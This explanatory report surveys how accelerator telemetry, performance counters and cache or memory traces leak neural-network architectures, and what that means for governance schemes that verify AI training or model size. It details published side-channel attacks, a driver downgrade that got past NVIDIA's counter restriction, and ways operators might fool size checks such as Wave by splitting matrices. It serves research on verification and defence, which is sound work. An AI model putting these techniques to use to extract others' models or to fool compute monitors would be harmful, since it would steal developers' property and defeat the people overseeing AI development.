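# Accelerator telemetry as a side channel: what workload monitoring reveals about proprietary AI models

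## What accelerators report and what an architecture secret is

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most of the arithmetic in training or running a neural network. It also takes readings of its own state, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Engineers call these readings telemetry, and data centres collect them to find faulty or idle chips. Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using telemetry to check compliance if one or more governments restrict large training runs. An outside party, called the verifier, would have to check what the chips in a data centre are doing. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips, and it generally wants to keep the design of its models secret.

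What the verifier needs to know and what the operator wants to hide both affect the same readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that recognises training from readings taken once a second. They call those readings privacy-preserving because the detector never accesses the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (numbers the developer chooses, such as how many layers the model has). This is correct about what the software reads, but it doesn't settle what an observer can infer from the readings. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Energon, which reads a GPU's power and temperature through the same NVIDIA software library and identifies the family and hyperparameters of the model running on it. Such an attack uses a side channel, a physical or timing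 effect that reveals something a computation was not meant to output, and so does a verifier who relies on telemetry.

### The signals, from coarse to fine

The coarsest figures come from the building and the server. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the power that language models use, lists rack power meters and server management interfaces as sources of coarse wall-power readings, which include everything else on the circuit as well as the accelerators.

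NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, provides readings for a single chip through its management library, NVML. The *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilisation, memory, temperature, power, clocks and running processes among the things a program can query. Rahman and Tajdari use nine such signals, including the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) point out in *Part-time Power Measurements* that reading the power figure needs no administrator rights, so ordinary users can normally do it.

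A program can query NVML at any rate, but the power reading it gets back changes slowly. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the reading refreshes about every 20 milliseconds on the V100 and every 100 milliseconds on the newer A100 and H100. On the A100 and H100, the finest available reading averages only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so it misses three quarters of the running time. The H100's default reading is an average over the past second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) treats such one-second averages as too slow to separate short phases of a computation and relies mainly on NVML's running total of energy.

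Performance counters, which are hardware tallies of events such as instructions executed or bytes loaded, give finer detail. Ordinary users could once read them, but NVIDIA restricted them to administrators after researchers published an attack in 2018, according to its support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. An administrator can open them again with one setting. How often anyone reads them depends on how much this slows the workload. Rahman and Tajdari report that a monitoring proposal called WAVE, which collects counters for each small program the GPU runs, adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. Collecting averages of the same activity adds far less. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings, includes the activity of the arithmetic units and the memory every 100 milliseconds on H100 and H200 chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recommends a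 reading at least every 30 seconds for operators who want to track efficiency across many machines. A reporting rule that required "performance counters" without fixing the interval would therefore leave it largely unsettled how much operators must disclose.

Memory and cache traces record which data a program fetched and when. No chip reports them as telemetry, so an observer has to construct them. A cache is a small, fast memory that programs on the same hardware often share. A program can time its own accesses to the cache and infer from the delays what another program has just loaded. The speed of the attacker's timing loop sets the sampling rate. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys such attacks on ordinary processors and GPUs. Someone with physical access to the machine can instead tap the wires between the processor and its memory.

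Instruments outside the chip sample the fastest. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200 and took 10 million samples a second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampled the same model of chip about 200,000 times a second. An antenna can also pick up radio emissions. These methods all require someone to get near the hardware, and a current probe produces only one stream of numbers, while NVML produces several. But a current probe is attractive to a verifier because the operator's software can't falsify its readings before they are reported, as it could with NVML readings.

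A probe captures less additional information than its higher sampling rate suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal from AI workloads lies below about 20 kilohertz, and their detector lost little accuracy when they discarded 255 of every 256 samples. But they were sorting workloads into broad classes, and recovering finer details of a model's structure may require the discarded samples.

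### What there is to steal

A model's architecture is its structure, as distinct from its weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token's list with information from other tokens. It does this several times in parallel on different slices of the list, and each parallel copy is called an attention head. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, expanding its list, commonly to four times the width, and shrinking it back.

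These choices fix the size of the model, at least roughly. Let *L* be the number of layers and *d* the width. Attention uses four matrices of *d* × *d* weights, which makes 4*d*². The feed-forward part uses one matrix of *d* × 4*d* and another of 4*d* × *d*, which adds 8*d*². The total is

parameters ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*².

Kimpson's experiments used a small transformer with 8 layers and a width of 1,024. The formula gives 12 × 8 × 1,024², or about 101 million parameters, but he states 168 million. The formula omits the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. Two such tables for a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens would account for the difference. In a model with many billions of parameters, these tables are a much smaller share of the total.

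Inferring a model's architecture from its size is harder, because different architectures can have the same size. Under the formula, a model with 2 layers and a width of 2,048 has the same count as Kimpson's, and so does one with 32 layers and a width of 512. The number of attention heads does not enter the formula, since heads only divide up existing matrices.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which complicates the count. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* explains that a router in such a layer sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Suppose a layer holds eight experts of the usual size and uses two for each token. It stores 4*d*² + 8 × 8*d*² = 68*d*² weights but computes with only 20*d*² of them per token. Memory use then depends on the weights stored and arithmetic on the weights used, so an observer who can see both can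 estimate how the developer laid out the experts.

The value of this information to a rival is debatable. Mohammadi and colleagues treat trained models as intellectual property and count architecture design and hyperparameter tuning among the costs of building one. A competitor who knows the final settings can skip some of that work but would still need the data and computing power to train a model. Whether the settings count as a trade secret is a separate legal question.

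### Why the computation shows

Almost all of a transformer's work is matrix multiplication, and the amount of work depends on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on their values. Multiplying *n* tokens by a matrix of *d* × *m* weights takes about 2*ndm* operations, and the chip must first fetch the *dm* weights from memory. Doubling a model's width quadruples the weights and the arithmetic in every layer.

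How long a workload takes depends on these quantities and on two hardware limits. According to *LLM-PowerTrace*, an H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. When a language model reads a prompt, which engineers call prefill, it processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times, so arithmetic limits its speed. Memory limits the speed when the model writes an answer one token at a time, called decode, because it fetches every weight for only a couple of operations. Kimpson relies on this difference. A monitor he had fitted without any examples of prefill flagged all of it as unfamiliar.

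The same figures indicate how fine a reading's time resolution must be. By the formula, one layer of Kimpson's model holds about 12.6 million weights, or 25 megabytes at two bytes each. An H100 needs at least 7.5 microseconds to fetch them, and 60 microseconds for all eight layers. An NVML power reading averaged over 25 milliseconds would blend about 400 passes through the whole model, while a probe at 10 million samples a second would take about 75 samples in a single layer. Larger models take longer, but even a layer 16,384 wide would take nearly 2 milliseconds on one chip, much less than the NVML averaging period.

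Slow readings can reveal an architecture even though they cannot separate one layer from the next. An average over 400 passes still depends on the shape of the model, because the shape determines how the chip divides its time between arithmetic and waiting for memory. Energon worked from averages of this kind.

Power follows from the arithmetic because every switching transistor costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

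*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each one costs and *P*₀ the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. The awkward term is *r*. It changes with the number format, with the voltage, with where the data sit and with the values being multiplied. Measurements on an older generation of chip technology put the cost of a single arithmetic or on-chip memory operation anywhere from 0.03 to 100 picojoules. Different workloads can therefore draw exactly the same power, and nobody can run the equation backwards from a power trace to a unique computation.

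This ambiguity protects the operator somewhat, though probably less than it appears to. Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who deliberately varies *r* to mislead an inspector. When a company runs standard software on standard settings, *r* stays within a much narrower range, which an observer can measure on a chip of the same type. The dependence on the values being multiplied also weakens secrecy, because it gives the weights themselves a faint influence on the power draw.

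### The phases of a training step

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times, and Gargiulo and Kulp divide the cycle into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse and calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference, which means running a finished model, uses only forward passes.

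The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari treat as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to disguise training. The update does little arithmetic but has to read and rewrite the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, and in their recordings it shows up as a short, deep dip in power. They consider this dip the most distinctive feature of training.

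The length of each phase also depends on the model, which is a problem for the operator. One step takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so an observer who times the cycle and knows the chip's speed can work out the product of parameter count and batch size, but not either one separately. The length of the update depends much less on the batch and should grow with the number of weights the chip has to rewrite. The dip, which is the clearest sign of training, would then also give a rough measure of the model's size. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Gargiulo and Kulp used the dip only to recognise training.

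### Grades of leakage, and what an accuracy figure means

Side-channel studies report very different achievements under the same word, "leakage". Four grades cover most of them:

- **Workload class:** whether the chip is training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated to AI.
- **Family or size:** which broad design the model belongs to, or about how many parameters it has.
- **Layer-by-layer structure:** the type, order and dimensions of the layers, including heads and experts.
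- **Weights:** the learned numbers themselves, which amount to the working model.

To check compliance with a ban on training, a verifier needs to know the workload class. For a threshold on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations above which a United States executive order required reports until its repeal in January 2025, the verifier needs the total amount of arithmetic, which is closer to revealing the model's size. The verifier doesn't need the dimensions of individual layers in either case, so in principle a report could satisfy the verifier without revealing the architecture, though whether real signals can be separated this way is an empirical question.

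An accuracy figure also depends on the question the observer had to answer. In closed-set identification, the observer has already measured a list of models and picks the one that is running. In open reconstruction, the observer recovers the structure of a model that no outsider has measured. An observer who always picks correctly from 20 known models gains log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, but only if the target is on the list. A developer's unreleased architecture normally would not be on it. An observer with perfect closed-set accuracy on public models may therefore learn very little about a secret one beyond which public model it most resembles.

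Published results also need careful interpretation. If an attack identifies each layer correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it identifies all the layers of an 80-layer network correctly in under 2% of attempts. But most transformers repeat the same layer throughout, so an attacker may only need to measure one layer accurately and count the repetitions.

Gargiulo and Kulp report 97% accuracy on models that were not used to fit their classifier, which only had to label each workload as training, inference or non-AI work. Their result shows that the signs of training carry over from one model to another, which helps a verifier, but it doesn't show whether anyone could reconstruct the new model.

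### Who might be watching

Another tenant on the same cloud machine has the least access. Cloud companies often divide one GPU among customers, and NVIDIA's multi-instance feature gives each customer separate compute units and memory but not a separate power meter. In the attack in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, an unprivileged program reads the whole device's power draw while the victim's workload runs in a separate partition. Wang and Oswald (2024) write in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that GPUs also expose performance counters more openly than CPUs do.

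The cloud provider controls the host machine, so it can read NVML and turn on the counters. Some governance proposals would have providers monitor their customers for undeclared training. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider watching it, but a domestic regulator may receive its telemetry by legal order. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists workload classification among the field's unsolved problems and warns that governments could use hardware monitoring for unreasonable surveillance of people who use such chips for legitimate purposes.

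A foreign inspector under an international agreement would trust the operator least and might have the best instruments. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can rely on, which is a reason for inspectors to use their own probes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also discuss cameras and checks of building designs. Such an inspector would alarm the operator more than any other visitor. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that in some futures governments would guard the details of their AI workloads as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

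Finally, a thief may break into the systems of any of these parties and take whatever data they kept. A thief would learn little from a regulator that stores only a one-word answer for each chip, but a regulator that stores years of readings from several developers, along with their declarations of what each run was, holds the kind of labelled data that closed-set identification requires.

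## Cache and memory traces that reveal layer dimensions

Two attacks from 2018 and 2020 recovered the layer-by-layer structure of neural networks by tracking how the networks used memory. Neither would work unchanged in a modern data centre, but they show why a model's dimensions leak and how detailed an observer's data had to be.

Both attacks targeted convolutional networks, which recognise images. A layer in such a network slides small square filters, also called kernels, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches. The input's depth is its number of channels. The first layer's input usually has three, one for each colour, and a later layer's input has one for every filter in the previous layer. A filter of width *R* covers the full depth *D*, so it holds *D* × *R*² weights.

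### Counting blocks in a matrix multiplication

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas showed in *Cache Telepathy* (2020) that a model's layer dimensions leak through ordinary mathematical software. Neural-network frameworks pass their matrix multiplications to a library such as the open-source OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL. Large matrices don't fit in a processor's cache, so the library cuts them into blocks of a fixed size and processes them in order. Anyone can look up the block sizes in the OpenBLAS source code. A second program on the same processor can time its own accesses to the shared cache to detect when the library starts a new block. An observer can then count the blocks and estimate the size of the matrix.

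A count alone would be accurate only to the nearest block, but the duration of the last blocks gives a finer estimate. On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, one dimension came in blocks of 512 rows. Suppose a matrix has 1,800 rows. OpenBLAS processes two full blocks and then splits the remaining 776 rows into two blocks of 388. These take about 76% as long as a full block, so the observer estimates

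2 × 512 + 2 × 0.76 × 512 ≈ 1,802 rows.

The estimate needs a full block for comparison. If a dimension is no longer than two blocks, the observer learns only an upper limit.

An attacker can then work out a layer's dimensions from those of its matrices. Frameworks commonly compute a convolution by flattening each filter into one row of a matrix, which then has as many rows as there are filters and *D* × *R*² columns, where *D* is the input depth and *R* is the filter width. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a 64 × 576 matrix in a layer with an input depth of 64. The matrix has 64 rows, so the layer has 64 filters. Each filter has 576 / 64 = 9 weights per channel, so it is 3 × 3.

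The calculation depends on knowing the input depth. With a depth of 16, the same 576 columns would mean a 6 × 6 filter. The observer gets the depth from the number of filters in the previous layer, working forwards from the input image, whose depth is public. The method also assumes that filters are square, since a 1 × 9 filter would produce a matrix of the same size as a 3 × 3 filter. It can't distinguish a filter that moves in larger steps from a separate operation that shrinks the output afterwards, because both reduce the next matrix by the same amount.

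Some networks also have shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition takes time, so a shortcut shows up as an unusually long pause between two matrix multiplications. Looking for these pauses revealed the shortcuts in some parts of the networks that Yan and colleagues tested, but failed where the matrices were small and the pauses short.

### How far the search narrowed

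Yan and colleagues tested their attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used public image networks, and counted the architectures that remained possible afterward. They monitored the cache with Flush+Reload, which requires the observer and the victim to share one copy of the library in memory, and with Prime+Probe, which requires only a shared cache.

| Library and technique | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
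|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The paper's abstract gives only the OpenBLAS figures, 16 and 512, which Mohammadi and colleagues repeat in their survey. The last row matters because most cloud providers disable the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs, so an observer in a commercial cloud would probably have to use Prime+Probe. Against ResNet-50 running on MKL, Prime+Probe left far too many candidates to test because it could not follow the different method MKL uses for small matrices. Leaving out one of the network's four kinds of module reduces the number of candidates to 41,472.

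The starting figures also depend on how one counts the candidates. Yan and colleagues allowed each convolutional layer 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter widths, which makes 352 combinations. They counted only the five distinct layers of VGG-16 and assumed that the observer already knew the number and types of layers, which gives 352⁵, or 5.4 × 10¹². The preprint of the same paper (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) gave more than 10³⁵, presumably because it counted all 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, which gives about 3 × 10³⁵ by the same method. Both versions end with 16 candidates, so the final number is a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction.

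Even the list of 16 candidates depends partly on convention. The cache often gave only a range for a dimension, and the attack narrowed it by assuming square filters and filter counts in multiples of 64. This is open reconstruction, as defined earlier, because the observer needs no recordings of the victim model, but it works only within an assumed family of designs. The list would miss a design that broke with these conventions, which is the kind a developer has most reason to keep secret.

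To choose among the remaining candidates, an attacker would train each one and compare the results. Yan and colleagues assumed two GPU-days per network and put the cost with OpenBLAS at about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50. Training every candidate doesn't scale to large language models. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, so a rival could hardly afford to train 16 full-size candidates. But the rival might not need to, since a list of 16 plausible designs is already useful to an experienced team.

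### What encryption leaves visible

*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leakage* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) assumed an observer with much closer access. The target was a custom accelerator that kept its data in separate memory chips. The observer could choose the network's inputs and record every access to that memory, but could not read the contents, which might be encrypted.

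Encryption hides the values stored in memory, but according to the paper *Neural ORAM*, an observer outside the processor can still see the address of each access, whether it is a read or a write, and when it happens. In a neural network, the pattern of accesses follows from the structure of the layers, because each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back. When the accelerator reads addresses it has just written, which is called a read-after-write dependency, one layer has ended and another has begun. A shortcut connection appears as a read of data that an earlier, non-adjacent layer wrote.

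The same record separates the kinds of data. The accelerator only reads the weights during inference, whereas it writes a layer's output and then reads it in the next layer. Each kind occupies a continuous stretch of memory, so the observer can measure its volume. Let a layer's input have width *W* and depth *D*, its output width *W*′ and depth *D*′, and its filters width *F*. Then

input volume = *W*² × *D*

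output volume = *W*′² × *D*′

weight volume = *F*² × *D* × *D*′

These equations narrow the possible dimensions but don't always determine a single set. Hua and colleagues tested the attack on AlexNet, an early image network whose second layer is ambiguous. Its input is 27 × 27 with a depth of 96. The layer has 256 filters of width 5 and produces a 13 × 13 output, for a total of 13² × 256 = 43,264 values. A layer with 64 filters of width 10 and a 26 × 26 output would produce the same number, since 26² × 64 is also 43,264. Both layers would also have 614,400 weights, since 5² × 96 × 256 = 10² × 96 × 64.

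The observer can also use the running time, which depends on the amount of arithmetic, but it hardly helps in this case. The real layer computes a 27 × 27 output before shrinking it and needs about 448 million multiplications. The alternative needs about 415 million, only 7% fewer, so both stayed on the list of candidates.

For AlexNet as a whole, 24 structures remained. The first layer had two possible forms and the fifth had six. The second and third had two each, but their dimensions had to match, which left two combinations for the pair and 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 for the network. Hua and colleagues trained all 24 and found accuracies between 46.5% and 58.8%, which would let an attacker discard the weaker ones. SqueezeNet, a more compact network built from eight similar modules, had 329 valid combinations, or nine if all eight modules were assumed to be identical. The repeated layers of a transformer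 would help an attacker in the same way.

Some accelerators also leak information about the weights. Many outputs of a convolutional layer are zero, and a chip can save memory traffic by not writing the zeros. The number of writes then depends on the computed values, so an observer who varies the input can infer information about the weights. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the observer only needs to count the writes.

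Later work extended the approach to accelerators with more complicated patterns of data reuse. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known benchmark networks on two such designs. Preventing this leak requires changing the memory access pattern, for example by shuffling addresses, adding dummy accesses or keeping more data on the chip.

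### What has changed on current hardware

These experiments tested only inference on image networks, in conditions unlike those of a language model in a data centre. Yan and colleagues ran their victims on a single thread of a four-core workstation, with a library whose behaviour they had studied in advance. An attacker no longer always needs a known library. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called DeepCache, which works on compiled networks that don't use a shared library. It identifies each layer's type and settings by comparing segments of the cache trace with a reference database, so the attacker must have measured similar layers before.

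Cache and memory traces have become harder to collect for at least two reasons. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out that an attacker can't tap the memory bus when the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Data-centre accelerators such as the H100 keep their main memory in the package, so the observer that Hua, Zhang and Suh assumed would have nowhere convenient to attach a probe. Wang and Oswald also note that NVIDIA's multi-instance feature gives each customer a separate share of the cache, which removes the shared resource that *Cache Telepathy* relied on. Without such partitions, GPU caches can still leak. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Spy in the GPU-box, in which competition for cache space revealed information about a model on another GPU in the same system.

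Accelerators also obscure the signal by doing many operations at once. Lee and colleagues expect the timing of a dedicated accelerator to reveal little more than coarse patterns, such as the number of cycles for a whole layer. This protects individual weights better than the architecture, since Hua, Zhang and Suh used each layer's running time, among other measurements, to narrow down its dimensions.

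Work from 2025 and 2026 has found new leaks of information other than layer dimensions. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used cache traces in *I Know What You Said* to recover the text that people exchanged with language models running on local machines. A model looks up each token in a table, and the part of the table it fetches reveals the token. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2026) found in *THOR* that the running time of AMX, a matrix unit in recent Intel processors, depends on the values being multiplied. Even hardware isolation may not hide memory access patterns. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of isolated execution for AI agents, nobody has systematically studied how much a transformer's memory accesses reveal when it runs in isolation.

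None of these works reconstructs a transformer's architecture from cache or memory traces on a data-centre accelerator. Getting access to such traces seems to be a bigger obstacle than working out the dimensions from them. A transformer has no filter widths or step sizes to disentangle. Any of its main matrices reveals the width *d*, and the number of repetitions reveals the number of layers. An observer with a trace as detailed as the one in *Cache Telepathy* could probably recover the number of heads too, because the attention step multiplies smaller matrices whose size is the width divided by the number of heads.

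### Whether a workload report would be this detailed

The monitoring schemes described so far don't collect anything like these traces. Yan and colleagues sampled the cache every 2,000 processor cycles, which is less than a microsecond at ordinary clock speeds, while Rahman and Tajdari's detector takes one reading a second. NVML reports how much memory is in use and how busy it is, but not which addresses are accessed.

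Layer dimensions can leak even when a trace contains no memory addresses. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the amount of traffic between an accelerator and its memory over time. One classifier finds the boundaries between layers, and a second estimates each layer's dimensions. Memory activity is a common telemetry signal, so the protection has to come from the long interval between readings. *LLM-PowerTrace* records memory activity every 100 milliseconds, which is far too slow to separate one layer from the next.

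A log with one entry for each program the GPU runs would reveal much more. Matrix multiplications usually run as separate programs, so their durations and memory traffic would give an observer information similar to that in a cache trace, without a side channel. WAVE, the proposal that collects performance counters for each program, comes close to such a log.

Slow totals could also be enough to determine a transformer's basic dimensions if they included the right quantities. A language model stores some numbers for every token it has processed, which engineers call the KV-cache. In a plain transformer with *L* layers these amount to 2*Ld* numbers per token, while the weights number about 12*Ld*². Dividing one by the other gives

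12*Ld*² / 2*Ld* = 6*d*,

which reveals the width, and the number of layers then follows from the total. For Kimpson's small test model the result is 6,144, or 6 × 1,024, which is correct. An observer would need to see the memory used by the weights and how much the rest grows with each token. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and common practice would interfere with it. Many programs reserve the cache memory in advance, so its use doesn't visibly grow, and many recent models store fewer numbers per token, which adds another unknown. But it uses the same principle as the attack on AlexNet, where two volumes constrained the dimensions much more than one.

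At least one verification project would inspect memory directly. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, a LessWrong post, discusses monitors called virtual embassies, which would have to locate a model's feed-forward weights, outputs and KV-cache in memory without relying on a particular architecture and despite attempts to interfere. The project's earlier work used raw performance events to reconstruct the memory layout of models running on a CPU. A monitor that can find the weight matrices and measure their size has most of the information required to calculate the architecture, so whether the operator could keep it secret would depend on what the monitor passes on to the verifier.

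## GPU performance counters, used to copy a model or to check its size

Programmers read a GPU's performance counters to find out why their code runs slowly. Counters are much easier to collect than cache traces, and they contain similar information about the sizes of a model's matrices. Researchers first used them to infer the hyperparameters of other people's models. Wave, the monitoring proposal mentioned earlier, uses them to check whether a model is the size its operator claims.

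### The early attacks and NVIDIA's response

Naghibijouybari and colleagues published an early attack of this kind, *Rendered Insecure*, in 2018. Kim, Lim and colleagues write in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the attacker ran a program on the same GPU as the victim and read performance counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. Because the two programs shared hardware, the victim's activity changed the counts the attacker saw. The attacker also took readings from an ordinary interface for managing memory.

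These readings were enough to recover keystrokes and identify the websites a person visited. The only result about a neural network was the number of neurons in a simple network, part of a small benchmark program for testing hardware. That is one hyperparameter, much less than the layer-by-layer structure that Yan and colleagues recovered from cache traces.

NVIDIA then limited the counters to administrators, but Wei and colleagues got around the limit in *Leaky DNN* (2020). According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker and the victim used separate virtual machines that shared a GPU. The attacker replaced the graphics driver on its own machine with an older version that lacked the restriction. It could then read the counters and infer hyperparameters of three networks while the victim trained them: a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) and the image networks ZFNet and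 VGG-16. The attacker also exploited the way a GPU divides its time among programs to read the counters more often.

The restriction failed because it depended on software that the attacker controlled. NVIDIA has since built a stronger restriction into its data-centre chips. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode that runs a customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region that shields code and data from the machine's owner. In this mode, NVIDIA disables all performance counters to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. A separate developer mode allows profiling, and the chip's signed configuration report shows when that mode is on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the newer Blackwell chips also support confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists disabled traces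 and counters among the features that make a TEE suitable for running models confidentially.

### Identifying a neighbour's model without counters

Disabling the counters doesn't remove every leak between programs that share a GPU. Kim and colleagues' attack, TimeSlice-Sandwich, uses only the time the GPU gives to each program. By default, a GPU runs such programs in turn. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how long a turn can last, but Kim and colleagues found by experiment that the limit is about 2 milliseconds.

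Their attack program runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds. This is longer than one turn, so the GPU interrupts the loop, runs the victim for a turn and then lets the loop finish. The attacker measures the total time. Suppose it is 3.2 milliseconds, of which the loop took 2.5 and switching and measurement took about 0.2. Then

3.2 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.5 milliseconds,

which is how long the victim ran. By repeating the loop thousands of times, the attacker gets a long series of such durations, and the series has a different pattern for each model.

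Kim and colleagues recorded 100 training passes of each of 20 public image networks and fitted a classifier to identify which one a victim was training. They call this neural network recovery, although the classifier only chooses among those 20 networks. They report an average F1 score of 94.40%, which combines precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, with recall, the share of a model's runs that the attacker correctly identifies. Random guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time.

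This is closed-set identification, though the candidates were fairly similar. The list included versions of VGG with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, so the attack could detect a difference of two layers between networks it had already measured. It would not output a layer count or width for a network outside the list. The average score fell only from 94.80% to 94.00% when the victim used different training images from those in the attacker's recordings, which suggests that the pattern comes mostly from the architecture.

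The attack is less accurate when the GPU is running other programs. Kim and colleagues ran one to three additional programs on a consumer RTX 4090, and the F1 score averaged 73.74%. The average was 85.87% when the attacker had made its recordings with the same number of extra programs, and 67.67% when the number differed. The worst case was 50.16%. An attacker could partly compensate by checking how many programs are running, which any user can do, and using recordings made with the same number.

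Data centres can prevent this attack fairly easily. The attacker and victim have to take turns on one chip, so a developer that trains on whole GPUs isn't exposed to it. According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA's multi-instance partitions also block it as long as the attacker can't run a program inside the victim's partition. Their experiments used three consumer cards and no data-centre chips. They also found that a list of durations can identify a known model, which is more relevant to a reporting rule. The per-program log discussed earlier would include such a list, and a regulator wouldn't need to share the chip to get it.

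### Checking a claimed size

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters for oversight. It profiles the model directly, whereas the attackers in the earlier studies had to infer a victim's activity from its effect on shared hardware. The paper's published code (sept-usc's *Wave* repository) includes tests for two kinds of claim. The first is that a model is at least a certain size. The repository associates this claim with cloud inference, presumably because a provider might charge for a large model and run a smaller one. The second is that a model is at most a certain size, as a rule limiting large models would require.

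Wave measures the arithmetic and the bytes loaded for each kernel, which is a single small program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication. Suppose a language model is writing answers for *b* users at once and multiplies their tokens by a matrix of *d* × *m* weights, each stored in two bytes. In theory, the counters should show

arithmetic = 2 × *b* × *d* × *m* operations

weights loaded = 2 × *d* × *m* bytes.

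Dividing the operations by the bytes gives the batch size *b*, and the bytes alone give *d* × *m*, the width times the feed-forward width. The repository's tests of maximum size used a batch of 4, a width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 4,096. One feed-forward matrix would take about 33.6 million operations and 8.4 million bytes, a ratio of 4, the batch size.

To separate *d* from *m*, an observer needs a matrix whose proportions are known. Three of the four attention matrices, called query, key and value, each have *d* × *d* weights in a plain transformer. Together they take up 6*d*² bytes, so a load of about 100.7 million bytes implies a width of 4,096. If the same series of kernels repeats 32 times for each token, the model has 32 layers, and the formula from the first section gives

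12 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 6.4 billion parameters.

The repository compares measured loads for these three matrices with the theoretical values. The calculation is harder for real models because kernels also load data other than weights. Many recent models also have smaller key and value matrices, so the load alone doesn't determine the width.

Several architectures can therefore fit the same counts, so Wave searches for candidates that fit. Judging by how the repository defines its tests, the search looks for a counterexample to the operator's claim. If the operator claims at least 6 billion parameters, the solver looks for a smaller model that would have produced the same counts, and the claim stands if it finds none.

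Xu and colleagues tested each kind of claim at 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size. For a model that really has 8 billion parameters, the four cases would be:

| Claim | True? | Correct result | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 billion | Yes | No smaller model fits | Rejects an honest claim |
| At least 10 billion | No | A smaller model fits | Accepts a false claim |
| At most 6 billion | No | A larger model fits | Accepts a false claim |
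| At most 10 billion | Yes | No larger model fits | Rejects an honest claim |

The tests of minimum size used several configurations of the public language model families GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. Each test needed only two generated tokens, and the solver used the counts from the second token. sept-usc defines the errors in the table but doesn't state how often they occurred.

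The tests of maximum size also covered an operator who tries to cheat by splitting matrix multiplications into smaller ones. For example, a multiplication by a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix can become four multiplications by 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, with the same result. Each kernel then looks as if it belongs to a narrower model. The repository contains 14 cases: one with no splitting, three with every layer split, and ten with between one and five layers split at random.

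The test was small, since a width of 1,024 is tiny compared with that of a leading language model. Operators also routinely split large models across many chips for engineering reasons, so a verifier would often see legitimate splits that resemble the attack. The false claims were all at least 20% away from the truth, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that Wave can catch a model 5% over a limit.

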